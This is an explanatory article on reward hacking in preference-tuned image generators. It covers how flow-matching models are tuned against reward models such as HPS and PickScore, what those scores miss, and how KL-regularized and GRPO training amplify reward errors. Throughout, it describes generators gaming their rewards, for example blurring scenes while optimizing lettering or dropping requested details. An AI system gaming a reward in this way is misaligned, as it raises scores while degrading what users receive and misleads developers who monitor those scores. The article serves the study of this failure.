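# Reward hacking and specification failure in preference-tuned image generators

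## What does it mean for an image generator to hack its reward?

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. After the main training, developers often tune it further so that its pictures score higher with a reward model, which is a second network or a rule that stands in for what people want. Higher scores do not always mean better pictures. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.2, an openly available generator, using a human preference score and checks based on the prompt. When asked for a picture in the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model kept the style, but the tuned one drifted toward photorealism.

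Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how a generator makes a picture and when training uses the score.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators start from random noise and turn it into an image in small steps. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that training a diffusion model involves adding noise to real images and teaching the network to remove it. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports on leading systems, all from April 2025 to April 2026, and found that flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, had displaced the older diffusion objectives.

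The mathematics, which *Steering Fields* (2026) sets out, is short. An encoder compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, its latent, z₀. Another array of the same size, z₁, holds pure Gaussian noise. Training picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is all noise. The velocity along this straight line is always z₁ − z₀. The network predicts this velocity from the mixture, the time and the image's caption, and the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true velocity. Many different images could produce the same noisy mixture, so the network minimizes its loss by predicting the average velocity over the images that fit.

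Generation follows the line in reverse. The program draws fresh noise at t = 1, the network predicts a velocity for the user's prompt, and the program takes a small step in the opposite direction, toward the clean end. This repeats from each new position, for 50 steps in the FLUX.2 pictures that Ban and colleagues evaluated. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels.

The prompt is an input to the prediction at every step, but no step compares the finished picture with the prompt. Because the starting noise differs each time, one prompt produces many different pictures, some better than others. A generator is in effect a probability distribution over images for each prompt, and tuning changes how likely each image is.

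### Where the score enters training

All ten systems in the survey had the same training stages: pre-training on captioned images, continued training on cleaner, larger images, supervised fine-tuning on a small curated set, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on scores for its own output. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one of Alibaba's models. Pre-training took 700,000 steps at low resolution, and another 250,000 steps brought the model up to images 2,048 pixels across. Fine-tuning took only about 10,000 steps on strictly filtered and manually curated pictures, and was meant mostly to improve how the output looked.

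Up to this point, the network learns to reproduce existing pictures from their captions. In preference tuning, the generator makes its own pictures, reward models score them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the scores covered aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and the realism of portraits. Some methods skip the reward model and learn directly from pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other.

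Imitating training data is not enough to make an image generator follow its prompts reliably. Lamba and colleagues point out that training for likelihood is not the same as training for faithfulness, meaning how completely and exactly an image carries out its prompt. A picture of a bowl of apples can be plausible even if it shows the wrong number of apples. Captions from the web are also often short and vague, and sometimes wrong, as *Lens* (2026), a report on a generator of that name, notes. Supervised fine-tuning helps, but according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, the longer it goes on, the more the output collapses toward the most frequent patterns in the curated set.

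Developers say that supervised training alone falls short. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a model that still did not consistently meet users' expectations after all the supervised stages, and *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) says that supervised objectives do not fully capture qualities such as style consistency and stable prompt fidelity. Preference tuning is also practical, because people who could neither paint the ideal picture nor write down a formula for it can usually say which of two pictures they like better.

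These are developers justifying their own pipelines, so outside votes are stronger evidence. On Arena, a website where people compare pictures from two models without knowing which model made which, Ban and colleagues' final tuned version of FLUX.2 scored about 1,202, against 1,133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the tuned model would win roughly 60 percent of direct comparisons. Their recipe combined several rewards and included detectors for known hacks, so the result is evidence that careful tuning helps, but it is little evidence about tuning on a single score.

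### Proxy, hack and specification failure

Training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people want. The true reward has no formula, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains why the available image scores can only approximate it. Networks trained on human choices are reliable only on pictures like those in their finite training set. Rules, such as an object detector or a program that reads lettering, measure only one attribute.

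Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower true quality. Specification failure is broader and means that a training objective, whether it consists of votes, scores or captions, does not express what people want. It can occur without hacking. For example, a reward that does not penalize extra limbs is misspecified even if the tuned generator draws no more of them than before.

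Reward hacking takes more forms outside image generation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from loosely built environments, in which an agent might find a bug that lets it skip the task. An image generator has hardly any environment, because the episode ends once it produces a picture and a scorer grades it. Its hacks therefore nearly always consist of doing exactly what a flawed score specifies.

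He and colleagues give a formal definition. They treat the generator as a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next, slightly cleaner image at each step, with a reward only at the end. Write J(π, R) for the average true reward that π earns, J(π, P) for its average proxy reward, and π₀ for the reference model, the frozen generator from which tuning starts. The proxy P is hackable if

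J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, P).

At least one generator with the highest possible proxy score makes worse pictures, on average, than the untuned generator.

The formula comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which responds to an earlier definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which needs no reference model. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, but the owner would score the other two rooms higher, by 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so the proxy is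 not hackable even though it omits the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. By that test, practically every usable image score is hackable, so the label does not distinguish good scores from bad ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the definition more useful by asking whether optimizing a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under a particular starting policy. They also required the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Without this condition, the exact negative of the true reward would count as a hackable proxy, even though nobody would choose it as a proxy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when cars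 drive as people usually do. Optimizing it hard produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck behind them never arrived.

He and colleagues leave the correlation out of their version, but it explains why hacking surprises developers. The score may track quality well on the pictures the reference model tends to make, and stop tracking it only on the pictures that tuning produces later.

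Skalse and colleagues describe a typical curve in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. A generator whose training stops a little past the peak is over-optimized, but if it still beats the reference model, it does not count as hacked under this definition. Averages can also hide failures on particular kinds of prompt. Ban and colleagues' first tuned FLUX.2, the one with the storybook problem, beat the original on Arena by 1,190 to 1,133. If votes are the true reward, that model was an improvement. But when the team reviewed 205 of its failures, one of the two recurring patterns was photorealism in place of a requested style. This suggests that a generator can improve overall and still have hacked its reward on one kind of prompt.

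### Three causes of a wrong picture

A bad picture alone does not show that an image generator hacked its reward. Suppose a tuned generator receives the prompt "a toy shop window with eleven teddy bears and a sign reading OPEN" and returns eight bears, one with three arms, under a crisp sign on a smeared and noisy street.

The bears may be missing because the generator lacks the ability to draw the right number. He and colleagues found that their starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produced the right number of objects about one time in a hundred when the prompt called for ten or eleven. Tuning can only reinforce pictures that the generator sometimes makes. At that rate, with their 24 attempts per prompt, nearly four batches in five would contain no correct picture. Training on smaller numbers can help, though. After training on one to nine objects, their best model got ten right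 38 percent of the time and eleven right 18 percent. Inability can also result from specification failure, since web captions rarely spell out details such as the number of objects, and a model that never learned to count may have had little to learn from.

The bear may have a third arm because the reward didn't penalize extra limbs. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with a visible artifact, such as a duplicated limb or a warped object. HPS, a widely used reward model trained on human preferences, scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. An object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

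An image generator rewarded only for legible lettering is likely to hack that reward by neglecting the rest of the picture. When He and colleagues trained a generator this way, using a standard method with no penalty for drifting from the reference model, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93. HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. In their example, a storefront with a name on it came out with a blurred background and visible artifacts. Good lettering in a good picture would have scored just as well, but training found an easier way to get the same reward.

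Comparing the tuned generator with its reference model helps to tell these cases apart. Inability exists before tuning and persists even when the reward favors a correct picture. A fault that the objective merely ignores should appear about as often before tuning as after. A hack grows as the score rises. Some published uses of the term "reward hacking" look too broad by this test. Hong and colleagues count artifacts as reward hacking, but part of their evidence is that their own artifact detector showed no meaningful improvement during training with existing rewards. That result fits an ignored fault at least as well as an exploited one.

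Developers sort failures in a similar way, because the remedies differ. Zhao and colleagues describe an automated system that sends cases of missing knowledge back to pre-training and sends poor prompts to a program that rewrites them. The system treats alignment problems, which they attribute to insufficient reinforcement learning, by adjusting the reward. That adjustment is essential for a hack, because more training against the same score would make it worse.

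None of this requires a generator to intend anything, although words such as "hack" and "exploit" suggest intent. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean only a search process, such as gradient descent, that tends to move toward policies with a higher proxy reward. In the toy shop case, the training program generates a batch of pictures for the prompt, and a text reader scores them. The pictures with the sharpest letters score above the batch average, even if the street is blurred, and the update makes pictures like them more probable. Repeating this over thousands of batches is enough to produce the hack. When a user later types a prompt, the tuned network receives the words and some noise, but not the score.

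## What do the reward models measure, and what do they miss?

The text reader in the toy shop example measures only lettering. Most reward models cover more of the picture, but each still gives it a single score. Some don't use the prompt. Others compare the prompt with the picture as a whole, predict people's preferences, or check whether the picture matches each part of the prompt.

### The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore

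The simplest widely used score comes from an aesthetic predictor that estimates the rating people would give an image. It takes only the image as input, so a picture of a horse gets the same score whether the user asked for a horse or a bowl of apples. LAION, the group behind a very large open collection of captioned web images, released the predictor. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trace its training data in *Human Preference Score v2* to two sets of human ratings, AVA for photographs and Simulacra for generated images. These ratings also left a stylistic bias. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found in *HPSv3* that the predictor strongly favored oil paintings, so they retrained the design on 20,000 newly annotated images before using it to select photographs for their dataset.

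CLIPScore does depend on the prompt. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that encode images and text. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, u, the other turns the prompt into a list of the same length, v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

CLIP represents each image and caption as a list of numbers. It was trained to make an image's list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. This training included no judgments of which pictures look good, and CLIP predicts such judgments badly. On the newest test set that Ma and colleagues used, CLIP scored the picture people had chosen higher in 48.6 percent of pairs, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

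### From votes to a score

Preference rewards learn from comparisons. A person sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If pictures A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each picture a 50 percent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Ma and colleagues show that the training losses of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS, four widely used preference rewards, all reduce to this objective.

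Suppose the prompt asks for a lighthouse with a rowing boat. Picture A is lovely but has no boat, and picture B is plainer and has one. If 65 percent of voters choose A, the best fit is

r_A − r_B = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

The fitted model therefore scores the image without the boat 0.62 higher, even if no voter thought leaving out the boat was an improvement. Some may not have noticed it was missing, and others may have noticed but liked the light on the water better, but the gap is the same either way. The 35 percent who wanted the boat affect only the size of the gap, which would have been 2.20 if they had been 10 percent.

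The formula determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every picture for a prompt would change no probability, so a score means little by itself. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that one generated face scored 0.79 on ImageReward, 20.52 on PickScore, 0.30 on HPSv2.1 and 9.23 on MPS.

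The preference reward models differ more in their networks and in the people who supplied the preferences than in their mathematics. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used staff at a data annotation company, who ranked four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts. Its reward model uses BLIP, which combines image and text features before producing a score. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences through a public web app where people wrote their own prompts and chose between the results. PickScore, the model trained on those choices, keeps CLIP's two separate encoders and multiplies their outputs together, with a learned scaling factor. When users declared a tie, training pushed the two pictures toward equal scores.

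HPSv2 is also a retrained CLIP, but contractors made the choices it was trained on. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS, which gives separate scores for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, amount of detail and overall preference. For each score, a mask keeps only the prompt words relevant to it. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together.

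Ma and colleagues compared how often each score favors the picture that people chose, on test pairs from three of the datasets:

| Score | Input | Starting network | Human judgments behind it | Pick-a-Pic (%) | HPDv2 (%) | HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | image | CLIP | ratings of single pictures | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| CLIPScore | image and prompt | CLIP | none | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
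| ImageReward | image and prompt | BLIP | 137,000 choices | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | image and prompt | CLIP | 584,000 choices | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | image and prompt | CLIP | 798,000 choices | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | image and prompt | CLIP | 918,000 choices | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | image and prompt | Qwen2-VL | 1.5 million choices | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

On HPDv2, the test set that accompanies HPSv2, the LAION predictor matched 76.8 percent of the choices without seeing a single prompt. It did better than ImageReward, which had the prompts. Looks alone evidently explain most of those votes. Part of the reason is that the HPDv2 test set pits strong generators against much weaker ones, whose pictures are worse in every way. On Pick-a-Pic, where the generators were closer in quality, the LAION predictor was no better than guessing. (Guessing scores 56.8 percent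 there, because Kirstain and colleagues gave half points for ties.)

Reward models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on about 65 percent of pairs. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy superhuman because their human judges managed only 68.0 percent, but those judges were guessing what another user had in mind when writing a prompt. People also agree less often when the pictures are more alike. In HPDv2, annotators agreed 93 percent of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 65 percent of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In preference tuning, all the pictures in a batch come from the same generator, so the reward model has to rank similar pictures, the kind people agree on least.

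### What the voters were told

The three main collections of votes asked people for different things. Users of the Pick-a-Pic app wrote their own prompts and were told to click the image they "personally prefer", so each user decided how much a missing object mattered. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture for agreement with the text, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set, and a written guide explained how to settle conflicts between these criteria.

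The annotation instructions for the HPD datasets, which were used to train the HPS models, combine personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and agreement with the text. The HPDv3 guideline lists fine detail, artistry and aesthetics alongside agreement with the text, and includes the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Under this guideline, an annotator could prefer an image of a lighthouse even if it left out the boat that the prompt asked for.

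The wording of such instructions affects how people vote. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Attractive faces ranked higher under both instructions, but the effect was stronger when the question was about aesthetics. The study was small and tested only faces, so it doesn't show how much the instructions would matter for a flaw such as a missing boat.

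What a reward model measures also depends on the prompts that voters saw. Wu and colleagues took many prompts from a public log of user requests, about 15 percent of which named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts with fewer style words, because the words often contradicted each other and put some generators at a disadvantage. This made the comparisons fairer, but once a style is removed from a prompt, the votes provide no evidence about whether a picture followed it.

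PickScore's behavior is consistent with training on votes that mix several motives. Kirstain and colleagues used different scores to select the best of 100 pictures for each prompt. PickScore's top picture had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's for 68.5 percent of prompts, and a higher CLIP score for matching the text than the aesthetic predictor's for 90.5 percent. When PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore's top picture was often more attractive, but sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

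### How HPSv3 filtered out disagreement

Ma and colleagues tried to make the votes more reliable. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of pictures, and annotators had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly to qualify. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and only pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95 went into training. This confidence differs from the share of votes, since one example has 8 votes out of 9 and a confidence of 0.98.

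Guo, Qian and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) object that such a filter discards disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show. They also note that almost 89 percent of the annotators were aged 18 to 40. Their objection is sound, but they overstate how much of the data was filtered this way. Of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 had to pass the 0.95 threshold. The rest came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward, users of the image generator Midjourney, and a part of HPDv2 that a separate network had selected.

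The filter may also have removed the most useful evidence about faithfulness. It would probably have dropped a pair with a 65 to 35 split over the lighthouse. The pairs most likely to remain are those in which one picture is better in every respect, or so much uglier that nothing else affects the choice. A network trained on such pairs gets few examples in which the more beautiful picture is the less faithful one, so its score for a beautiful picture that leaves out something in the prompt is partly extrapolated from other cases.

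HPSv3 allows for some uncertainty by predicting a center and a spread for each score instead of a single value. With the same network and data, this raised accuracy only from 76.3 to 76.9 percent on HPDv3, but from 70.6 to 72.8 percent on Pick-a-Pic. The spread describes uncertainty about one common ranking, so it cannot represent two groups of people who reliably want different things.

### Same words, different picture

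A reward model can also miss things that its voters noticed, because of how its network processes the prompt. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) describe how CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words", which registers the words in a sentence but not how they fit together, so it confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The same weakness affects attribute binding, which means attaching each property to the right object, because "a red cat on a blue chair" and "a blue cat on a red chair" contain the same words.

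CLIP's training task helps explain this. The network must pick an image's caption from a batch in which nearly all the others describe something else. Detecting a horse and some grass is usually enough, so training gives the encoder little incentive to represent which one is eating the other. If the encoder turns two captions into nearly the same list of numbers, the captions will score nearly the same for every picture, and a faithful picture will score barely higher than one with the roles reversed.

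Lin and colleagues tested CLIPScore and three reward models on Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To pass an item, a model must score both correct pairings above both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7 percent of items, and people passed 85.5 percent. ImageReward passed 12.8 percent, CLIPScore 7.8, PickScore 6.8 and HPSv2 4.0.

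A score can do worse than chance if it depends mainly on the picture. The more attractive picture then scores higher with either caption, so the item fails every time, whereas random scores would sometimes pass.

These figures date from 2024 and don't cover newer encoders. But PickScore is a fixed network, and Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) still used it to tune generators in *Arena-T2I Hard*, so its weakness with word order remains relevant. HPSv3's vision-language model gives it a better chance of relating words to parts of the picture. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, it predicted 76.9 percent of the votes in HPDv3, compared with 63.5 percent for a CLIP network trained under the same conditions. The gain is large, but predicting votes doesn't test whether a model can handle word order.

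Reward models sometimes fail even on simple prompts. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) had three people judge whether each of 27,500 pictures matched its prompt. In one example, for "a book and a teddy bear", CLIP, BLIP-2 (a similar network), ImageReward and PickScore all scored a picture that people had marked as wrong higher than one they had marked as right.

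Over the whole collection, Kim and colleagues measured how often a matching picture outscored a non-matching one for the same prompt, where 0.5 is chance. On prompts that combine two objects, CLIP scored 0.717 and PickScore 0.785. On prompts that specify a number of objects, CLIP scored 0.595, ImageReward 0.657 and PickScore 0.731. A network trained on votes for the more likable picture therefore learns something about faithfulness to the prompt. PickScore was trained on open-ended votes, yet it detected wrong counts better than CLIP, which was built to match images to text.

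### Detectors, text readers and questions

Another approach checks directly for the things a prompt names. An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds in an image, and a program compares the number and position of the boxes with the prompt. Kim and colleagues cite two such evaluation methods, DALL-Eval and VISOR. A text reader transcribes the lettering in the image, and a program compares the result with the words requested. These tools are trained on labeled objects and transcribed text, so votes about beauty don't affect the score.

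An object detector can't measure a melancholy mood or an illustrator's style. It also counts a bear with three arms as one bear, which is consistent with the detector's many tied scores in Hong and colleagues' artifact test.

Question-based scores can cover more of the prompt. In TIFA, as Lin and colleagues describe it, a language model breaks the prompt into simple questions with expected answers, a second model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right. The Davidsonian Scene Graph also records which questions depend on others. VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, asks a single question about the whole prompt t and uses the probability that the model answers yes:

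VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show 't'? Please answer yes or no.")

Asking a single question worked much better on Winoground. With the same answering model, VQAScore passed 46.0 percent of items, TIFA 16.0 and the Davidsonian Scene Graph 9.8. Splitting the prompt into several questions lost the information being tested. For a prompt with one person talking angrily on the phone and another sitting happily, the Davidsonian method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?" Reducing each answer to yes or no made the results worse still. One model answered yes to 80 percent of the questions whose correct answer was no, and using probabilities can still separate a low-probability yes from a high-probability one.

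VQAScore remains far below human performance, and Lin and colleagues say that it does not evaluate aesthetics. It also gives a single probability for the entire prompt, which is of little help when the image shows only 26 of the 30 things a user asked for.

### A checklist with dependencies

Ban and colleagues went back to separate questions but included the dependencies between them in the score. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions and lists which questions must succeed before another makes sense, giving a directed graph from parent questions to their descendants. A vision-language model judge then answers the questions from the picture. If a parent fails, all its descendants fail, whatever the judge would have answered. The score is the share of questions that pass.

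Their own example is "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", which becomes five questions. The scores for two faulty pictures work out as follows:

| Question | Depends on | Picture of a red dog sitting on a blue chair | Picture of a blue cat sitting on a red chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | none | no | yes |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | fails with question 1 | no |
| 3. Is there a chair? | none | yes | yes |
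| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | yes | no |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | fails with question 1 | yes |
| Score | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Without the dependencies, the picture of the dog could score 0.8, because a judge that sees a red animal on a chair might answer yes to questions 2 and 5. The second picture shows the checklist's advantage over a bag of words. The swapped colors lower the checklist score by two points out of five, but they might hardly change a CLIP-style score.

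Ban and colleagues tuned one generator with the dependencies and another without them. In comparisons judged by an AI model, the generator without them won 45.8 percent of the time, a real but modest difference.

The graph also gives errors weights that nobody chose. In the cat example, a missing cat lowers the score by three points and a wrong color lowers it by one, which seems reasonable. But in a long prompt with twenty details about the scenery and one about the number of bears, the wrong number of bears would lower the score by about a twentieth. The judge's mistakes also spread to dependent questions. In Ban and colleagues' training prompts, as many as 52 questions depended on a single parent, so one wrong "no" could cancel 52 correct answers.

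The choice of language model that writes the questions matters more for training than for ranking generators. Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second set of questions for their benchmark of 310 difficult prompts and rescored 11 commercial generators. No generator moved by more than one place in the overall ranking, but on individual prompts the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.67. The per-prompt correlation is more relevant to preference tuning, which compares pictures made for the same prompt.

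A checklist that tests faithfulness to the prompt also misses errors in anything the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt asks for a red cat on a blue chair, an image of a five-legged red cat on a blue chair would get full marks, because few people think to specify four legs.

Ban and colleagues also compared the checklist with public votes. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena but tenth of the 11 generators on faithfulness, while Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena but fourth on faithfulness. Across all 11 generators, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.64, so the paper goes too far in concluding that a high Arena rank fails to predict faithfulness. People's votes contain a good deal of information about faithfulness, but a reward model trained on them learns it mixed with everything else that made people like a picture.

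## How does tuning steer a generator toward the reward's mistakes?

Every reward model scores some pictures above better ones. Whether such a mistake shows up in a tuned generator's output depends on how large the mistake is, how often the reference model already makes that kind of picture, and how far training lets the generator drift from the reference model. A formula shows how these three factors combine.

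### Where training leads

Developers usually measure drift with the KL divergence. For one prompt, this is the average of ln(p(x) / p_ref(x)) over the tuned generator's pictures x, where p is the tuned generator's distribution and p_ref the reference model's. Tuning with a KL penalty then aims to maximize

(average of R(x) over the tuned generator's pictures) − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where R is the score and β is the price of drift. He and colleagues build on a known result, that one distribution does this best:

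p*(x) = (1/Z) p_ref(x) exp(R(x) / β)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing R in terms of p* turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum lies at p = p*. The ideal tuned generator therefore makes the same pictures as the reference model, with each picture's probability reweighted by exp(R/β).

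Suppose the prompt again asks for a lighthouse with a rowing boat, and the reference model makes only two pictures. The faithful one has the boat, a probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.26. The striking one has no boat, a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.30. These scores are invented, but they would be ordinary for HPSv2. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, measured an HPSv2 average of 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and up to 0.35 after tuning. The formula gives

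p*(striking) / p*(faithful) = (0.1 / 0.9) × exp(0.04 / β)

| β | exp(0.04 / β) | Faithful picture | Striking picture | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.264 |
| 0.04 | 2.7 | 77% | 23% | 0.269 |
| 0.02 | 7.4 | 55% | 45% | 0.278 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 14% | 86% | 0.294 |
| 0.005 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.300 |

The average score improves in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress, even though the generator draws the boat less and less often. The boat appears in more than half of the images at β = 0.02 and in one in seven at β = 0.01.

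A value of β has meaning only in relation to the scale of the scores. If a reward model's scores were all ten times as large, β would also have to be ten times as large to give the same table. Only the difference between two scores enters the ratio, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Because that difference sits in an exponent, a large scoring mistake can make a very rare picture common. Suppose the reference model also makes, once in a million attempts, a garish picture that the reward model scores at 0.40. At β = 0.01, its weight grows by exp(14), about 1.2 million, relative to the faithful picture, and it becomes the more common of the two. A reward model can therefore be right about nearly everything the reference model draws, and tuning can still favor its rare mistakes. Only a picture that the reference model never makes is certain to stay absent, because zero times any factor is zero.

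Real training runs stop well short of p*. Many also have no KL penalty, so their optimum is a generator that makes only the highest-scoring picture. The methods also use different information from the reward model, which affects how fast they steer the generator toward the reward's mistakes.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The most general method needs only a number for each finished picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call it DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. Its objective is the average reward,

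J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, c for the prompt and x₀ for the finished picture.

To raise J, training has to make high-scoring pictures more probable, but nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished picture, because the generator could have reached it along countless noisy paths. Black and colleagues get around this by treating each denoising step as a decision. At step t, the generator has the prompt and a noisy image xₜ, and it chooses the next, slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. Common samplers make that choice by drawing from a bell curve with a fixed spread σₜ around a center μ that the network predicts. The probability of a single step is then easy to compute:

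ln p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

The policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, adds up these steps and multiplies the sum by the reward:

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ ln p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

In each round, the program makes 256 pictures in 50 steps each and keeps all the intermediate images. It scores the finished pictures and subtracts the average score for the prompt. The update then moves the network's predicted centers toward the randomly sampled intermediate images that led to above-average pictures, and away from those that led to below-average ones. A second version makes several smaller updates from the same batch, corrects for changes in the network since it made the pictures, and limits how much each update can change a step's probability.

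In the lighthouse example, the update makes every step that led to the striking picture more likely, including the steps that left out the boat. The reward is one number for the whole picture, so the update cannot reinforce the beautiful light without also reinforcing the boat's absence. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes the same weakness in later methods, which give every step the same credit even though early steps fix the overall structure and late ones refine details.

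Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model Black and colleagues started with, never produced a correct image for "a dolphin riding a bike". Training therefore had no successes on that prompt to reinforce, so any improvement had to carry over from easier prompts.

A simpler alternative keeps the ordinary training loss and gives extra weight to the generator's own high-scoring pictures. This resembles the reweighting in the formula for p*, but the ordinary loss only approximates the probability of a picture. Black and colleagues compared this method with policy gradients on three rewards and found that policy gradients raised each one faster.

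### Comparing pictures within a group

DDPO needs randomness at every step. Flow-matching generators normally have none after the starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always lead to the same picture, and there are no decisions to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise at each step along with a correction that removes an equivalent amount. With v for the predicted velocity and dw for the random noise, the usual rule dx = v dt becomes

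dx = [ v + (σₜ² / 2t) (x + (1 − t) v) ] dt + σₜ dw

The term x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the pure noise z₁ in the mixture, since substituting zₜ for x and z₁ − z₀ for v gives z₁. Generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, so this term removes some of the estimated noise while dw adds new noise. In theory, the spread of images at each time stays the same as before. If dw adds too little noise, the pictures hardly differ and the reward improves slowly, but too much makes the images fall apart and training fail.

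The generator then makes a group of G pictures for one prompt, and each gets an advantage based on how it compares with the rest:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

With ρ for the ratio between a step's new and old probability, the objective averages the following over all pictures and steps:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL

With clipping, an update gains nothing by changing a step's probability by more than a fraction ε. The KL term here is a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the tuned and reference models predict.

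Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the reward model's errors. If nine faithful pictures of the lighthouse each score 0.26 and a striking one scores 0.30, the mean is 0.264 and the standard deviation is 0.012. The striking picture then has an advantage of 3, and each faithful one has an advantage of −0.33. If the striking picture had scored only 0.2604, its advantage would still be 3. A difference that might be pure noise in the reward model therefore affects the generator as much as a real one. Such noise is most likely to be amplified when the pictures in a group are nearly alike, which is also when people agree least about which is better.

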